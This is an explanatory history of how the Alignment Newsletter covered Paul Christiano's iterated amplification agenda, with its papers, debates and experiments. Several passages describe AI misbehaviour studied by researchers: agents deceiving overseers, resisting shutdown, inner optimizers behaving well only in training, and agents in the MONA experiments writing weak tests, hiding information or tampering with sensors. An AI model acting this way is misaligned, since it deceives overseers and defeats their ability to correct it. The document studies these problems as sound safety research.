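# How the Alignment Newsletter covered Paul Christiano's iterated amplification, 2018 to 2019

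## The newsletter and the research agenda it reported on

The Alignment Newsletter is a digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, as a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and sent it out about once a week. The newsletter repeatedly covered iterated amplification, a way of training AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed it. In his scheme, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an existing AI system. The answers become training data for a better system, which then helps the person with harder questions.

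### The newsletter's format and readers

Shah opened most issues with "Highlights", the few items he thought most worth reading. Below them he sorted the week's other papers and posts under headings such as "Learning human intent", "Interpretability" or "Forecasting". A full entry has a summary of the work, followed by a separate paragraph marked "Rohin's opinion" ("My opinion" in the early issues). Many items appear only as links.

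The newsletter grew out of a seminar at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for the group. Shah already summarised papers for his own notes and offered to do all of it. After a little under two months of internal emails, he sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018 to himself and one test recipient. He was fairly new to the subject. According to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*, he had begun his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI only at the start of his fourth year. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks soon joined to cover robustness. Both signed their entries. Shah wrote the entries on Christiano's posts in the winter of 2018 to 2019.

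After a year, Shah published a retrospective. The newsletter had 889 subscribers on 5 April 2019, and just over half of them typically opened an issue. The size of the audience puzzled him, because he estimated that most of the technical and strategy researchers in AI safety numbered only 100 or 200. When he looked up 25 random subscribers, six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in AI safety, and he could not easily find another five. He kept writing for technical safety researchers and assumed that readers knew their jargon. By May 2022 the newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

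At first he aimed to tell researchers what to read. The summaries grew longer over the year, and he came to want some of them to be good enough that a researcher could skip the original. He thought the opinions were probably the key feature, since people who write up an idea already believe it matters, and a researcher who did not do the work can correct for that. He was less sure about the value of the newsletter as a whole. Each issue took him about 15 hours, and outside CHAI he got a comment on the content only once every three or four weeks. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth the effort, but he saw a real chance that better information would change his mind.

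According to the retrospective, Shah decided at the start to avoid strong criticism of any particular piece of research. He  expressed sharp disagreement on the Alignment Forum (a site for alignment researchers), by email, in person, or in the version of the newsletter that only CHAI saw instead. Readers can therefore take a warm opinion of iterated amplification in the public issues as some evidence of what he thought, but can infer very little from a short or neutral one.

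He also worried about information cascades, in which a whole field comes to believe something because everyone read it in the same place. He thought only big ideas he repeated often could spread that way. His example was his own opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the danger comes from a superintelligent agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal. Iterated amplification would have been another candidate. By December 2018 he was telling readers that he had little to add about it because he had already discussed it so much.

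### The problem Christiano set himself

Most of that talk concerned *Iterated Amplification*, in which Christiano (2018) gathered 22 posts and a preface into five parts: the problem, the intuitions behind his approach, the scheme itself, the open questions, and possible ways to answer them. He wrote nearly all of the posts, many before 2018. He advised readers that the intuitions might matter more than the scheme, though they were much less formal. The preface presents the work as a research programme, not a finished solution. The programme aims to align scaled-up versions of the machine learning systems people were already building.

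Shah covered the first three posts on the problem in issue #33, in November 2018. "The Steering Problem" is a thought experiment about whether programmers with black-box access to human-level cognitive abilities could write a program as useful as Hugh, a well-motivated person with those same abilities. Christiano defined a program P as more useful than Hugh for a purpose X if any project that uses a simulation of Hugh to accomplish X can be efficiently converted into one that uses P instead. "Human-level abilities" also needs a definition, and one option is to assume a system that answers yes-or-no questions in ordinary language as well as Hugh does. Shah liked that the post treats the abilities AI researchers create as material for safety work rather than as the enemy. But he thought that anyone worried about human extinction would also have to show either that AI is unlikely to threaten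 humanity before it reaches human level or that the solutions carry over to weaker systems. He mostly accepted that weaker systems posed no such threat.

"Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" narrows "alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes the operator wants them is still aligned, though it has made a mistake. Christiano deliberately left correcting such mistakes out of the definition because he thought the extra subproblems in a broader definition were much less urgent and would need quite different techniques. He conceded that nobody could yet say precisely what an AI system's "motivation" is.

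This post drew Shah's most substantial opinion on the opening part of the sequence. He wrote that people usually divide the problem into defining the behaviour we want and then finding a way to obtain it. He read Christiano as first getting a system that is trying to do what we want, then making it competent enough to succeed. Shah preferred this division because it isolates the urgent part of the problem, which is motivation. He also argued that a solution must exist, since humans already try to help one another. The new division leaves room for the person and the AI to interact, and he expected its safety guarantees to weaken gradually where they failed. The older division, with its perfect maximisers of a fixed goal, had produced mostly negative results. The one serious drawback he saw was that the new division is informal and imprecise, and might prove intractable to work on.

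The third post, "An unaligned benchmark", describes a dangerous system that programmers could already write. It learns a model of how the world responds to actions, a model of reward based on people's preferences, and a policy for choosing actions. A search procedure uses the two models to simulate and score many futures, and the policy learns from the search. Shah called it essentially the algorithm of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, with the rules and the score learned from data. With strong enough neural networks, the system could outperform people, but it could fail in two ways. It might optimise for making people *think* that things are going well. Or, as it gained more control over the world, it might move into situations unlike its training data, where the search would find states that the reward model scores highly by accident. That could disturb the world further and cause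 other AI systems to fail.

Christiano used this design as a benchmark because the further an aligned system falls short of it, the more tempting the unaligned one becomes. Shah agreed because he often thought the hard part of alignment was strategic, since a safe design helps only if the people who build powerful AI choose to use it.

"Prosaic AI alignment", in #34, gives the reason for working on such systems. Christiano used "prosaic" for general AI built without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, probably by reinforcement learning (training by reward) with large neural networks. He argued that such AI was plausible and that researchers could study it now because they knew its general shape. If it arrived, it might arrive soon, which made preparation more valuable. The chief counterargument is that nobody can align such a system without a deep understanding of intelligence.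 Christiano replied that no one should be confident of that, and that strong evidence of impossibility would be useful because it could persuade people to coordinate on not building the system. Shah added only that he agreed with the post "quite strongly". Developments since then have supported the premise. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks trained in part by reinforcement learning, though they are also trained on enormous quantities of human text, which the summary in #34 does not mention.

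### One turn of the loop

Iterated amplification starts with a person, H, and an AI agent, A, which is fast but limited. When H faces a question too hard for either, H breaks it into smaller questions, hands each to a copy of A, and combines the replies. Shah wrote this combined system as H[A] in issue #36, *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*. H[A] is slower but more capable than A, and building it is the amplification step. In the distillation step, programmers train a new agent, A′, to give the answers H[A] would give, but quickly. H then works with copies of A′, which makes H[A′], and the cycle repeats.

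Ajeya Cotra's post "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" explains this, and Shah called it "a great simple explanation of the scheme" in #35. The post starts from a trade-off between imitation and free search. A system that only imitates people is fairly safe because it stays within the range of human behaviour, but it can't find solutions that no person would have found. Searching freely for whatever scores well can turn up those solutions, but also disastrous ones if the score is slightly wrong. The loop is an attempt to get new abilities without the free search.

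Cotra compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go without human games. Its neural network quickly proposes promising moves. The amplification step is a tree search that uses the network repeatedly to explore how the game might go, and finds better moves than the network alone would choose. The distillation step trains the network to predict the result of the search, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Christiano had already drawn the parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), where he suggested that researchers could build candidate solutions into AlphaGo Zero's design and test which of them work.

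The comparison with AlphaGo Zero explains how iterated amplification works better than it explains why it would be safe. The rules of Go determine who won, and AlphaGo Zero also trains on those results, so habits that lose games tend to disappear. A person using A to judge a hard policy question has no such rules to determine whether the answer is right. A commenter on Christiano's post made the related argument that an arbitrary training step that updates the network is not safe, and that making distillation safe looked like the hardest part of the approach.

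In his summary of Cotra, Shah says that the scheme depends on both steps preserving alignment. The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. If the first agent is aligned, H[A] is aligned whenever A is, and A′ is aligned whenever H[A] is, then every later agent is aligned as well. The induction requires every step to hold, so even small chances of failure accumulate. If each round had an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that the system was still aligned after a hundred rounds would be about 37 per cent. Christiano answered that a sufficiently corrigible agent, one that helps people to correct it, would tend to repair small errors instead of passing them on.

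Capability must also keep growing. Shah covered Christiano's more exact treatment of this in #42, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. A policy C is reachable from a policy A if a chain of policies leads from A to C, such that amplifying each one yields something at least as good as the next. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper set, such that no amount of amplifying a member of the lower set gives a policy as good as any member of the upper. If an obstruction exists, the loop stalls in the lower set. Shah was fairly optimistic that one person thinking for a very long time could surpass present human performance. Ought, a research organisation, had begun to study with human volunteers whether the same thinking still works when it is divided into pieces.

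The last condition is that running the finished agent should take about as many resources as running an unaligned competitor. Training it might take far more, and Shah leaves that open in his summary. According to #35, "Benign model-free RL", Christiano's own version of the scheme, works only for agents that learn what to do without a learned model of the world. The benchmark system in #33 is built around such a model. For systems like this, Christiano proposed tracing the learned models back to a large number of human decisions, but this still needed progress on amplification, robustness, and specifying what counts as bad behaviour.

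### The order of the coverage

Readers of the newsletter met these ideas in pieces, and not in the order given here. Shah first summarised "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" in #2, in April 2018, and "Factored Cognition", a post by Ought's Andreas Stuhlmüller on splitting up hard thinking, in June. On 2 July he highlighted and recommended "Paul's research agenda FAQ", by Alex Zhu, but didn't summarise it because it was long and covered a lot. Newcomers who read the FAQ itself might still not have got an account of the whole agenda. A later overview, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, says the FAQ clarifies important points but doesn't put them in the context of the whole. According to the same overview, Cotra's post is easy but limited, and Christiano's sequence is quite difficult.

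OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), dated 22 October, announced the first experiments, which used only toy problems. Shah covered the accompanying paper in #30. The Alignment Forum launched at about the same time. The sequence page is dated 29 October, but GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading the forum's posts, lists the preface under 10 November. Christiano planned a new post every two or three days on average.

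In *Alignment Newsletter #31*, Shah (2018) prepared for a large number of posts by giving each of the forum's three new sequences its own heading. He explained that he would probably have highlighted every post, so readers should treat them all as highlighted. As a result, "highlight" no longer distinguished the posts he admired from those he merely included. The sequences paused around the end of the year, and #40 announced their return.

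| Issue | Date | Items on iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| #2 | 16 April 2018 | "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", first summary |
| #12 | 25 June 2018 | "Factored Cognition", first summary |
| #13 | 2 July 2018 | "Paul's research agenda FAQ", highlighted but not summarised |
| #30 | October 2018 | The amplification paper |
| #31 | 5 November 2018 | Launch of the Alignment Forum and its sequences |
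| #33 | November 2018 | "The Steering Problem"; "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" again; "An unaligned benchmark" |
| #34 | November 2018 | "Prosaic AI alignment"; posts on approval and on HCH, an idealised process of people consulting copies of themselves |
| #35 | December 2018 | Corrigibility; Cotra's post; "Benign model-free RL" |
| #36 | December 2018 | "Factored Cognition" again |
| #40 | January 2019 | The amplification paper again, with the summary and opinion from #30 |
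| #42 | January 2019 | Reward engineering and capability amplification |

The forum had scheduled the last posts of the sequence for early February 2019, and after that the newsletter had less to report. From #54, in spring 2019, Shah put each issue's main subject in its title. In the index to Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), no title from #54 to #78, at the end of the year, mentions iterated amplification. Titles cover only the lead items, so those issues may well contain shorter entries on it. Related work appears in the titles of #79, on recursive reward modelling, and #86, on debate and factored cognition.

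## Keeping an agent aligned as it becomes more capable

In the part of his sequence on intuitions, Christiano gave his main reasons for thinking that an agent could stay aligned through repeated amplification. Shah covered those posts in issues #34 and #35, in late 2018.

### Acting on approval

In "Approval-directed agents", Christiano proposed an agent, Arthur, that takes whichever action its overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly after long reflection. Most designs for a powerful AI agent instead give it a goal and let it find ways to achieve it. Christiano's design doesn't lock in a goal or a way of making decisions, because Arthur can change either if Hugh approves. Christiano also expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal can end up working against its operator, but if Arthur is slightly wrong about what Hugh approves of, it should only be worse at helping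 him.

In exchange, Arthur can't outperform Hugh. Shah pointed out that an agent that always plays the chess move Hugh likes best would probably lose to Garry Kasparov. Arthur would still save Hugh a lot of work, because Hugh can think for a long time about each rating during training, and Arthur learns to act on the ratings quickly.

Hugh also has to choose his rating scale carefully. In an example from #34, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing if a car drives over it, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other. Driving across is best unless the bridge would collapse, so Arthur expects driving to score 0.99 and waiting to score 0.01. He therefore drives, even though a 1 per cent chance of disaster is far too high.

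A graded scale can reverse Arthur's choice. Suppose Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for waiting and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Driving then has an expected score of 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, so Arthur waits. With these ratings, any penalty above 9 would make him wait. Shah includes only the all-or-nothing case in his summary, as a warning that Hugh and Arthur may know different things.

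Large penalties are hard to learn from when disasters are rare, a problem Christiano discussed in a later post, "Thoughts on reward engineering". Programmers could show the agent high-stakes decisions more often and shrink the rewards to match. If they show a decision 100 times as often and divide its reward by 100, the decision's overall weight stays the same. Shah didn't see how programmers would know in advance which decisions to pick.

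His summary in #34 ends with several open problems. It wasn't clear how to define approval, especially from examples, or whether such an agent could be as useful as one with a goal. The agent might also develop goals internally, and someone else might gain control of the approval data.

### An overseer slightly ahead of the agent

Shah gave his central reason for hope in his opinion on these posts. He argued that a goal-directed agent needs an extremely intelligent overseer, because a goal can look right to the overseer and still be slightly wrong. An approval-directed agent may need an overseer only slightly smarter than itself. The overseer tells it what to do, notices when it makes a mistake or pushes a rule of thumb too far, and corrects it. Developers could therefore start with a person and a less capable AI system, then improve both together.

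"Approval-directed bootstrapping" explains how the overseer could keep up with the agent. Hugh, the overseer, consults Arthur, the agent, while rating Arthur's possible actions, so Hugh's judgement improves as Arthur does. Shah thought bootstrapping and approval fitted together well, because bootstrapping gives a way to make the overseer smarter, and approval gives a way to build an aligned agent from a slightly smarter overseer.

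Shah already liked arguments of this form. In issue #11, from June 2018, he highlighted "A general model of safety-oriented AI development" by Wei Dai, a regular writer on alignment. In Dai's model, a team of humans and AI systems keeps building new AI systems and adding them to the team, and tries to preserve alignment at every step. Shah had been calling this the "induction hammer" and had used it a lot in his own thinking, especially to ask which properties would be easiest to preserve.

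Shah's hope depended on the agent having no information hidden from the overseer. Christiano calls the problem of meeting this condition "informed oversight". An example in #42 shows why a smarter overseer isn't enough. An agent asked to draw original artwork might copy an existing picture and change it slightly. The overseer sees only the finished picture and may reward the agent for originality. Shah called this information gap a major issue and considered it the strongest argument that alignment requires transparency, meaning ways to see how a system reaches its decisions.

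The same entry compares ways for an overseer to train an agent. The agent can imitate the overseer, or programmers can infer a reward from the overseer's behaviour. Both methods work poorly when the agent can't do what the overseer does, because it then ends up in situations its training didn't cover. The overseer can instead rate the agent's own actions, which avoids this problem but takes a lot of the overseer's time. Shah thought direct ratings were the most likely way forward, if other techniques could reduce the number needed.

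### HCH

When Hugh consults Arthur, Arthur's answers depend on earlier ratings that Hugh gave with Arthur's help, so the process can be traced back through many layers. Christiano idealised this process as HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which answers a question exactly as Hugh would if he could put further questions to HCH. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as one way to formally define a person's enlightened judgement.

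Shah thought HCH was probably easier to analyse than bootstrapping because it leaves out the agent. But he preferred the interactive version, since an AI system seems much easier to control when people can keep giving it feedback. A proof that HCH gives good answers would therefore leave out this feedback, which he considered quite important for safety.

The definition also leaves open how the person at each point behaves, as William Saunders argued in "HCH is not just Mechanical Turk", which Shah covered in #45. The person might be a well-meaning worker from Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, or an overseer specially trained to answer questions corrigibly. Researchers might even replace the person with a table of answers to simple questions, which they could check in advance. Shah strongly agreed that better human behaviour could make both HCH and iterated amplification significantly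 safer.

### Corrigibility

Christiano's "Corrigibility", which Shah summarised in #35, describes an agent that helps its operator even with tasks that would change the agent, such as fixing mistakes in its design. Christiano argued that an agent acting on its overseer's short-term preferences should behave this way without a special rule. An overseer who wants to switch the agent off would prefer that it didn't resist. An agent usually has a reason to resist only if it's pursuing a long-term plan that it can't finish once it's off.

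Christiano expected such an agent to repair small errors because, even if it is slightly wrong about its overseer's values, it can still work out that the overseer wants it to understand them more accurately. It should then become better aligned over time. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction" in the original post. Shah explains the idea in his summary without using the phrase.

Shah wrote that he really liked this account and found it quite different from an earlier paper on corrigibility from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thought iterated amplification, or something like it, could plausibly produce a corrigible agent. One objection is that corrigibility might be hard to learn. Christiano replied that "Is the operator being misled?" doesn't seem a very hard question, and that more capable agents should answer it better. But an agent could recognise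 that it's misleading its operator and carry on, so the argument holds only if training also produces the right motivation.

"Benign model-free RL" combines approval, amplification and reinforcement learning. Shah gave no opinion on it, and told readers it was very similar to Cotra's introduction but used different language. That description undersells the robustness requirement Christiano added, which is that the new agent must stay benign in situations unlike its training data, even if it becomes incompetent there.

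### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had already disputed the claim that alignment would survive amplification. On 19 May 2018, MIRI published his "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" with Christiano's replies (MIRI, 2018). Shah highlighted it two days later in #7 and recommended it as a good explanation of common critiques.

Yudkowsky argued that a system of aligned parts needn't be aligned as a whole. He pictured a vast bureaucracy of people who each work for a day, pass messages to one another and never see the whole task. If the bureaucracy worked out something that none of its members understood, he said, they couldn't control how it used the result, however good their intentions. Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He thought particular optimisation pressures make systems misaligned, and he hoped to add capability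 without adding those pressures. Yudkowsky also doubted that such a bureaucracy could invent advanced mathematics, and Christiano wanted to settle that by experiment.

They also disagreed about imitation. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A programmer can easily check that it works, but it's much harder to rule out that it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person wouldn't add a hidden function like this, and Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in the scheme. But he thought exact imitation would need a system more capable than the person, and that an imitation only good enough to fool people offers no protection against harms people can't detect.

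Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on exact imitation. He wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's reasoning, plus techniques for finding situations where the agent would fail badly. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either proved impossible.

The amount of human thought required was another difficulty. Christiano had once suggested training a very large number of predictors and discarding any that gave bad answers. Yudkowsky estimated that removing each bad predictor might take 14 million samples of a person thinking for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of samples per predictor would be enough, but he had become pessimistic about the method for other reasons.

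Shah reported all these objections with Christiano's replies. He left out the Rubik's Cube example and Yudkowsky's overall verdict that the scheme can't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its builders already have an aligned superintelligence. Readers of the summary could easily have taken the objections for technical problems that further work might solve. Shah worried most about imperfect imitation and about whether divided thinking could reach high levels of capability. He was somewhat optimistic that strong interpretability tools would let the overseer understand the agent, but much less so if the scheme also needed formal verification.

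### Inner optimizers

"Imitation learning considered unsafe?", a forum post that Shah covered in #40, extends the worry about imitation. An AI system that imitates a corrigible person must also imitate how that person plans, and small errors could leave it with a planning process that pursues dangerous long-term aims of its own. Shah thought this was much like the problem of inner optimizers, which are trained systems that pursue a goal that may differ from the one used in training.

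The fullest treatment at the time was *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the subject of issue #58. They asked when a trained model will be an optimizer and how its objective will differ from the one it was trained on. The usual example is evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who pursue many other things.

An inner optimizer threatens approval-directed training because the overseer can rate only what the agent does. An agent with a different goal might choose the approved action every time during training, then behave differently once it has more freedom. Christiano partly anticipated this in his posts on approval, where he suggested that approval could also guide the agent's internal decisions about how to think. But programmers don't design those decisions in a large neural network, and they would need good transparency tools even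 to find them.

Shah later came to doubt part of the theory. In a draft opinion for the newsletter, he wrote that he found it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. He still expected the underlying problem, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but the intended objective doesn't.

### Preventing rare but catastrophic failures

The sequence turned to robustness with "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", which Shah (2019) summarised in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, dated 29 January 2019. Christiano was less concerned with an agent that behaves oddly in a strange situation than with one that uses its intelligence to pursue the wrong goal. He discussed three ways to prevent this.

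In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that make the agent fail, and programmers train the agent to handle them. The search will probably miss some failures. Christiano imagined a case where finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the thirtieth would take about 34 years. In verification, programmers try to prove that no input causes a catastrophe, but someone has to specify what counts as a catastrophe. Transparency lets programmers look inside the agent for signs of trouble, but repeatedly removing the problems they find may leave only hidden ones.

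Shah wanted more research on all of these but saw no reason to be optimistic that they would provide a strong argument for safety. He made similar points in a comment on the post and revised some of them after Christiano replied. He first objected that verification needs unlimited fast access to a specification. Christiano answered that the specification might be only somewhat slower than the agent. Shah accepted this and argued instead that verification would need far more queries than training does.

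Shah had also read Christiano's case for transparency as assuming that AI systems won't work well outside their training data. Christiano explained that he meant only that any part of a model that acts intelligently must have done something during training, so programmers have a chance to spot it then. Shah agreed that this made sense, but the newsletter's entry still has his original reading. Another commenter noticed that the forum had published an old version of the post eight days after Christiano wrote an updated one.

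The same issue covers "Learning with catastrophes", in which Christiano imagined an oracle that can label any sequence of events as catastrophic or not. With unlimited computing power, programmers could test the agent in every possible environment and train it to avoid each catastrophe. Shah pointed out that some environments would produce a catastrophe whatever the agent did, so the oracle would also have to judge whether the agent's actions were knowably going to cause harm. He thought that sounded very much like corrigibility.

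"Reliability amplification", in #44, deals with failures inside a single amplification step, which may use many copies of an agent, any of which could fail. Christiano's remedy was to ask several copies and have them agree on an action. If each copy has a chance ε of being malign, the chance that exactly one of three copies is malign is about 3ε, while the chance that two or more are is only about 3ε².

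A majority vote would almost remove the danger if all good copies gave the same answer, but they may reasonably differ. If the group picks one of the three answers at random, it chooses the malign copy's answer a third of the time, and the overall risk is back to ε. The method helps only if the good copies recognise one another often enough that the group chooses a good answer more than two-thirds of the time. If it does so 90 per cent of the time, a 1 per cent risk falls to about 0.3 per cent. The method also assumes that copies fail independently, which is doubtful when they share a neural network and see the same question.

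Shah said he was confused about what problem this was meant to solve. He had the same confusion about "Security amplification" in #45 and declined to give an opinion on it. That post concerns rare inputs, such as an unreasonably persuasive argument, that could cause an overseer or agent to fail. Christiano wanted amplification to make such inputs many times harder to find. The agent could reason in explicit, abstract steps that an attack would have to pass through, or it could word each sub-question in several ways and choose one at random.

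### Testing approval in practice

Shah later helped test a version of approval-directed training in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a January 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and others. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn a long plan that no person understands. Under MONA, each action earns credit only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. All the foresight in training therefore comes from the overseer. Christiano had suggested something similar in "Thoughts on reward engineering", where the overseer rates an action's likely long-term effects instead of waiting to see them.

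Three experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write weak tests that its code could easily pass. MONA removed this incentive, because success with the code no longer raised the reward for the tests. In the other experiments, agents could pass hidden information between steps or tamper with a sensor in a simple grid world. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating even when the overseer couldn't detect it.

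This relaxes Shah's condition from 2018. The agent may still know things that its overseer doesn't, but training no longer rewards it for using that knowledge in a long plan. Like earlier approval-directed agents, it gets no credit for a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. It might still work faster than a person, or find a new strategy and explain why it would succeed. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, and it doesn't solve the problem of inner optimizers. *Black-box make-AI-solve-it*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, lists MONA under an approach that assumes there are no inner optimizers.

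## Breaking hard questions into easier ones: the amplification paper and Ought's experiments

Approval-directed training needs an overseer who remains more capable than the agent. In iterated amplification, that depends on how many hard questions people can split into easier ones. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI tested the idea on small computational tasks, and Ought tested it with human participants.

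### A small graph and a large tree

Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B and C, from B to E, and from both C and E to D. A person wants to know the shortest distance from A to D but can see only the roads that leave A. They ask one assistant for the distance from B to D, which is 2, and another for the distance from C to D, which is 1. The distance from A to D is one more than the smaller answer, so it is 2. The assistant who handles B can work the same way, by asking for the distance from E to D, so nobody needs to see the whole map.

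If each question leads to ten subquestions, six levels of splitting produce a million questions at the bottom of the tree. At a minute each, one person would need almost two years of nonstop work to answer them. Iterated amplification avoids building this tree, because each round needs only one level of splitting. If distillation works, the first new agent can approximate a one-level tree, the second a two-level tree, and the sixth the full million-question tree.

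### The amplification paper

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried this on five tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Each task involves a large set of facts, such as a map. The agent can read all the facts, but whoever splits the questions sees only small pieces. The researchers wrote a program to play the person's part. It can look up basic facts, such as whether an arrow joins two points, and relies on the agent for the rest.

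| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items? | Ask about half the rounds, then the same number again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 linked definitions? | Find its definition, then ask for the two variables it uses | 6,000 |
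| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two answers | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points on a map with 64 points and 128 arrows? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains this one? | Ask for a point closer to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

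For shortest paths, the program asks the agent for the first point on the route, checks that an arrow leads there, asks for the remaining distance and adds one. Unlike in the example above, it doesn't ask about every neighbour. The agent's early guesses are poor, so the program compares each guess with another candidate, sometimes a random neighbour, and keeps the better one. Over many rounds these comparisons improve the guesses.

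At the start of training, the agent answers at random, and the program can answer only the easiest questions. The agent learns those answers and can then help with slightly harder questions, which it learns in turn. Meanwhile, a second model learns to predict how the program splits questions and combines answers. It soon does most of that work, so the researchers rarely have to consult the program. If people took the program's place, this would save them a great deal of time.

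Christiano and colleagues compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model trains on the correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks without those answers, with at worst a modest slowdown, but it needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed at most 24,000 calls to the program for any task.

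Shah described the method accurately in the Alignment Newsletter and reported that it matched supervised learning with only slightly more training steps. He didn't mention the extra computation or the small number of calls to the program, although the small number of calls is probably the paper's most useful practical result. He called the paper his new favourite explanation of how iterated amplification works and recommended reading it in full. But he warned that it leaves out a lot of Christiano's thinking and explains only one way to train an AI system with a smarter, better-informed overseer. That warning was needed, because the experiments measure whether the agent gets the right answers, not whether a capable agent would stay corrigible or avoid rare disasters.

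Shah told readers that the researchers had automated the human's part to make the experiments faster. The researchers were blunter about the drawbacks, writing that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways in which people would do it. The program that replaced the human also never makes a mistake or is misled by a bad argument, and none of the five tasks requires a value judgement. The researchers chose each range of questions so that it already included the subquestions the agent needed to practise on. The designers of a realistic system would have to anticipate those subquestions. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary and said later versions would probably use feedback from real people.

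The amplification paper still predicted that realistic tasks could be split into parts. Its example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. Copies of the agent could estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks, and a person would decide how much each of these mattered. The split needn't be efficient. If ten agents together do only 10 per cent better than one, their combined answer is still worth learning from. The paper also pointed out that human organisations often outperform individuals, even though they must manage politics and conflicting incentives. But colleagues in an organisation can talk for hours and build up shared knowledge over years. Ought set out to learn what people could do without those advantages.

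### Ought's factored cognition project

Ought used more people in place of the AI agents, whereas OpenAI had used a program in place of the person. The reason, according to a grant description from the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund Ought's work, was that nobody could yet test whether iterated amplification would produce highly capable, aligned agents, because the necessary machine learning didn't exist. Researchers could still study how to split questions by using people as stand-ins for AI.

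In Ought's design, each participant gets a workspace with one question and a short time limit, such as 15 minutes. They can ask subquestions, which other people answer in separate workspaces, but they don't see the rest of the problem. A question about a novel can't include the whole novel, so participants can pass each other pointers to long texts and open only the parts they need. Shah compared the design to a programming language whose basic operations are things a person can do.

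By July 2018, Ought had built two prototypes. Mosaic was a web application for creating trees of questions and answers, but it couldn't divide work among several people. Patchwork ran from the command line and had better support for multiple users and automation. After building Patchwork, Ought thought it had perhaps started on Mosaic too soon, and expected to rewrite large parts of it.

Ought had done no serious testing at that point. Individual users had tried Mosaic informally, but someone who writes every question in a tree already has the context that a real participant would lack. Ought planned to test the effect of true isolation with about five people over the next two months. Stuhlmüller later said that the early experiments, which changed a lot from week to week, were meant to improve the set-up, not to collect data. He thought it would have been a mistake at any point to stop refining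 the set-up and run it on a larger scale.

### Supervising the reasoning

Shah summarized Stuhlmüller's talk on the project a second time in issue #36, *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues*. There he separated the question of whether people can perform well if they have to reason in explicit steps from the question of how developers could use such reasoning to train an aligned AI system.

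Developers usually supervise a system's behaviour, rewarding good results and hoping that the system develops a good way of making decisions. Under "internal supervision", they would also provide training data on how to make decisions. Shah saw the appeal for safety, because the way a system makes decisions determines whether it is aligned. Such data takes a lot of work to produce if every task needs its own, but if people could demonstrate general ways of solving problems, the same data might serve many tasks. Shah wrote that iterated amplification doesn't require internal supervision and can also work with feedback on behaviour alone.

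He also expected a system that had learned the right procedure to cope better with new situations, and he cited research on neural networks that learn programs from step-by-step records of the programs running. Those networks generalised perfectly to longer problems, but the researchers had forced them to use a recursive structure, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller parts of the problem. The agent in the amplification paper has no such structure. It learns from the final answers, and Christiano and colleagues expected that it might solve a task completely differently from the person who split it up.

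Stuhlmüller later said his talk had mixed up three ideas under the name "internal supervision". Developers could train an agent to take small, visible steps that an expert approves. They could train it to reproduce only the answers of a large tree of experts, which is what distillation does. Or they could use interpretability tools to check that the trained agent is faithful to what the experts demonstrated. Because the tree is too large for an agent to imitate step by step, distillation alone doesn't give developers the control over reasoning that Shah found attractive, though readers of #36 could easily have thought it did.

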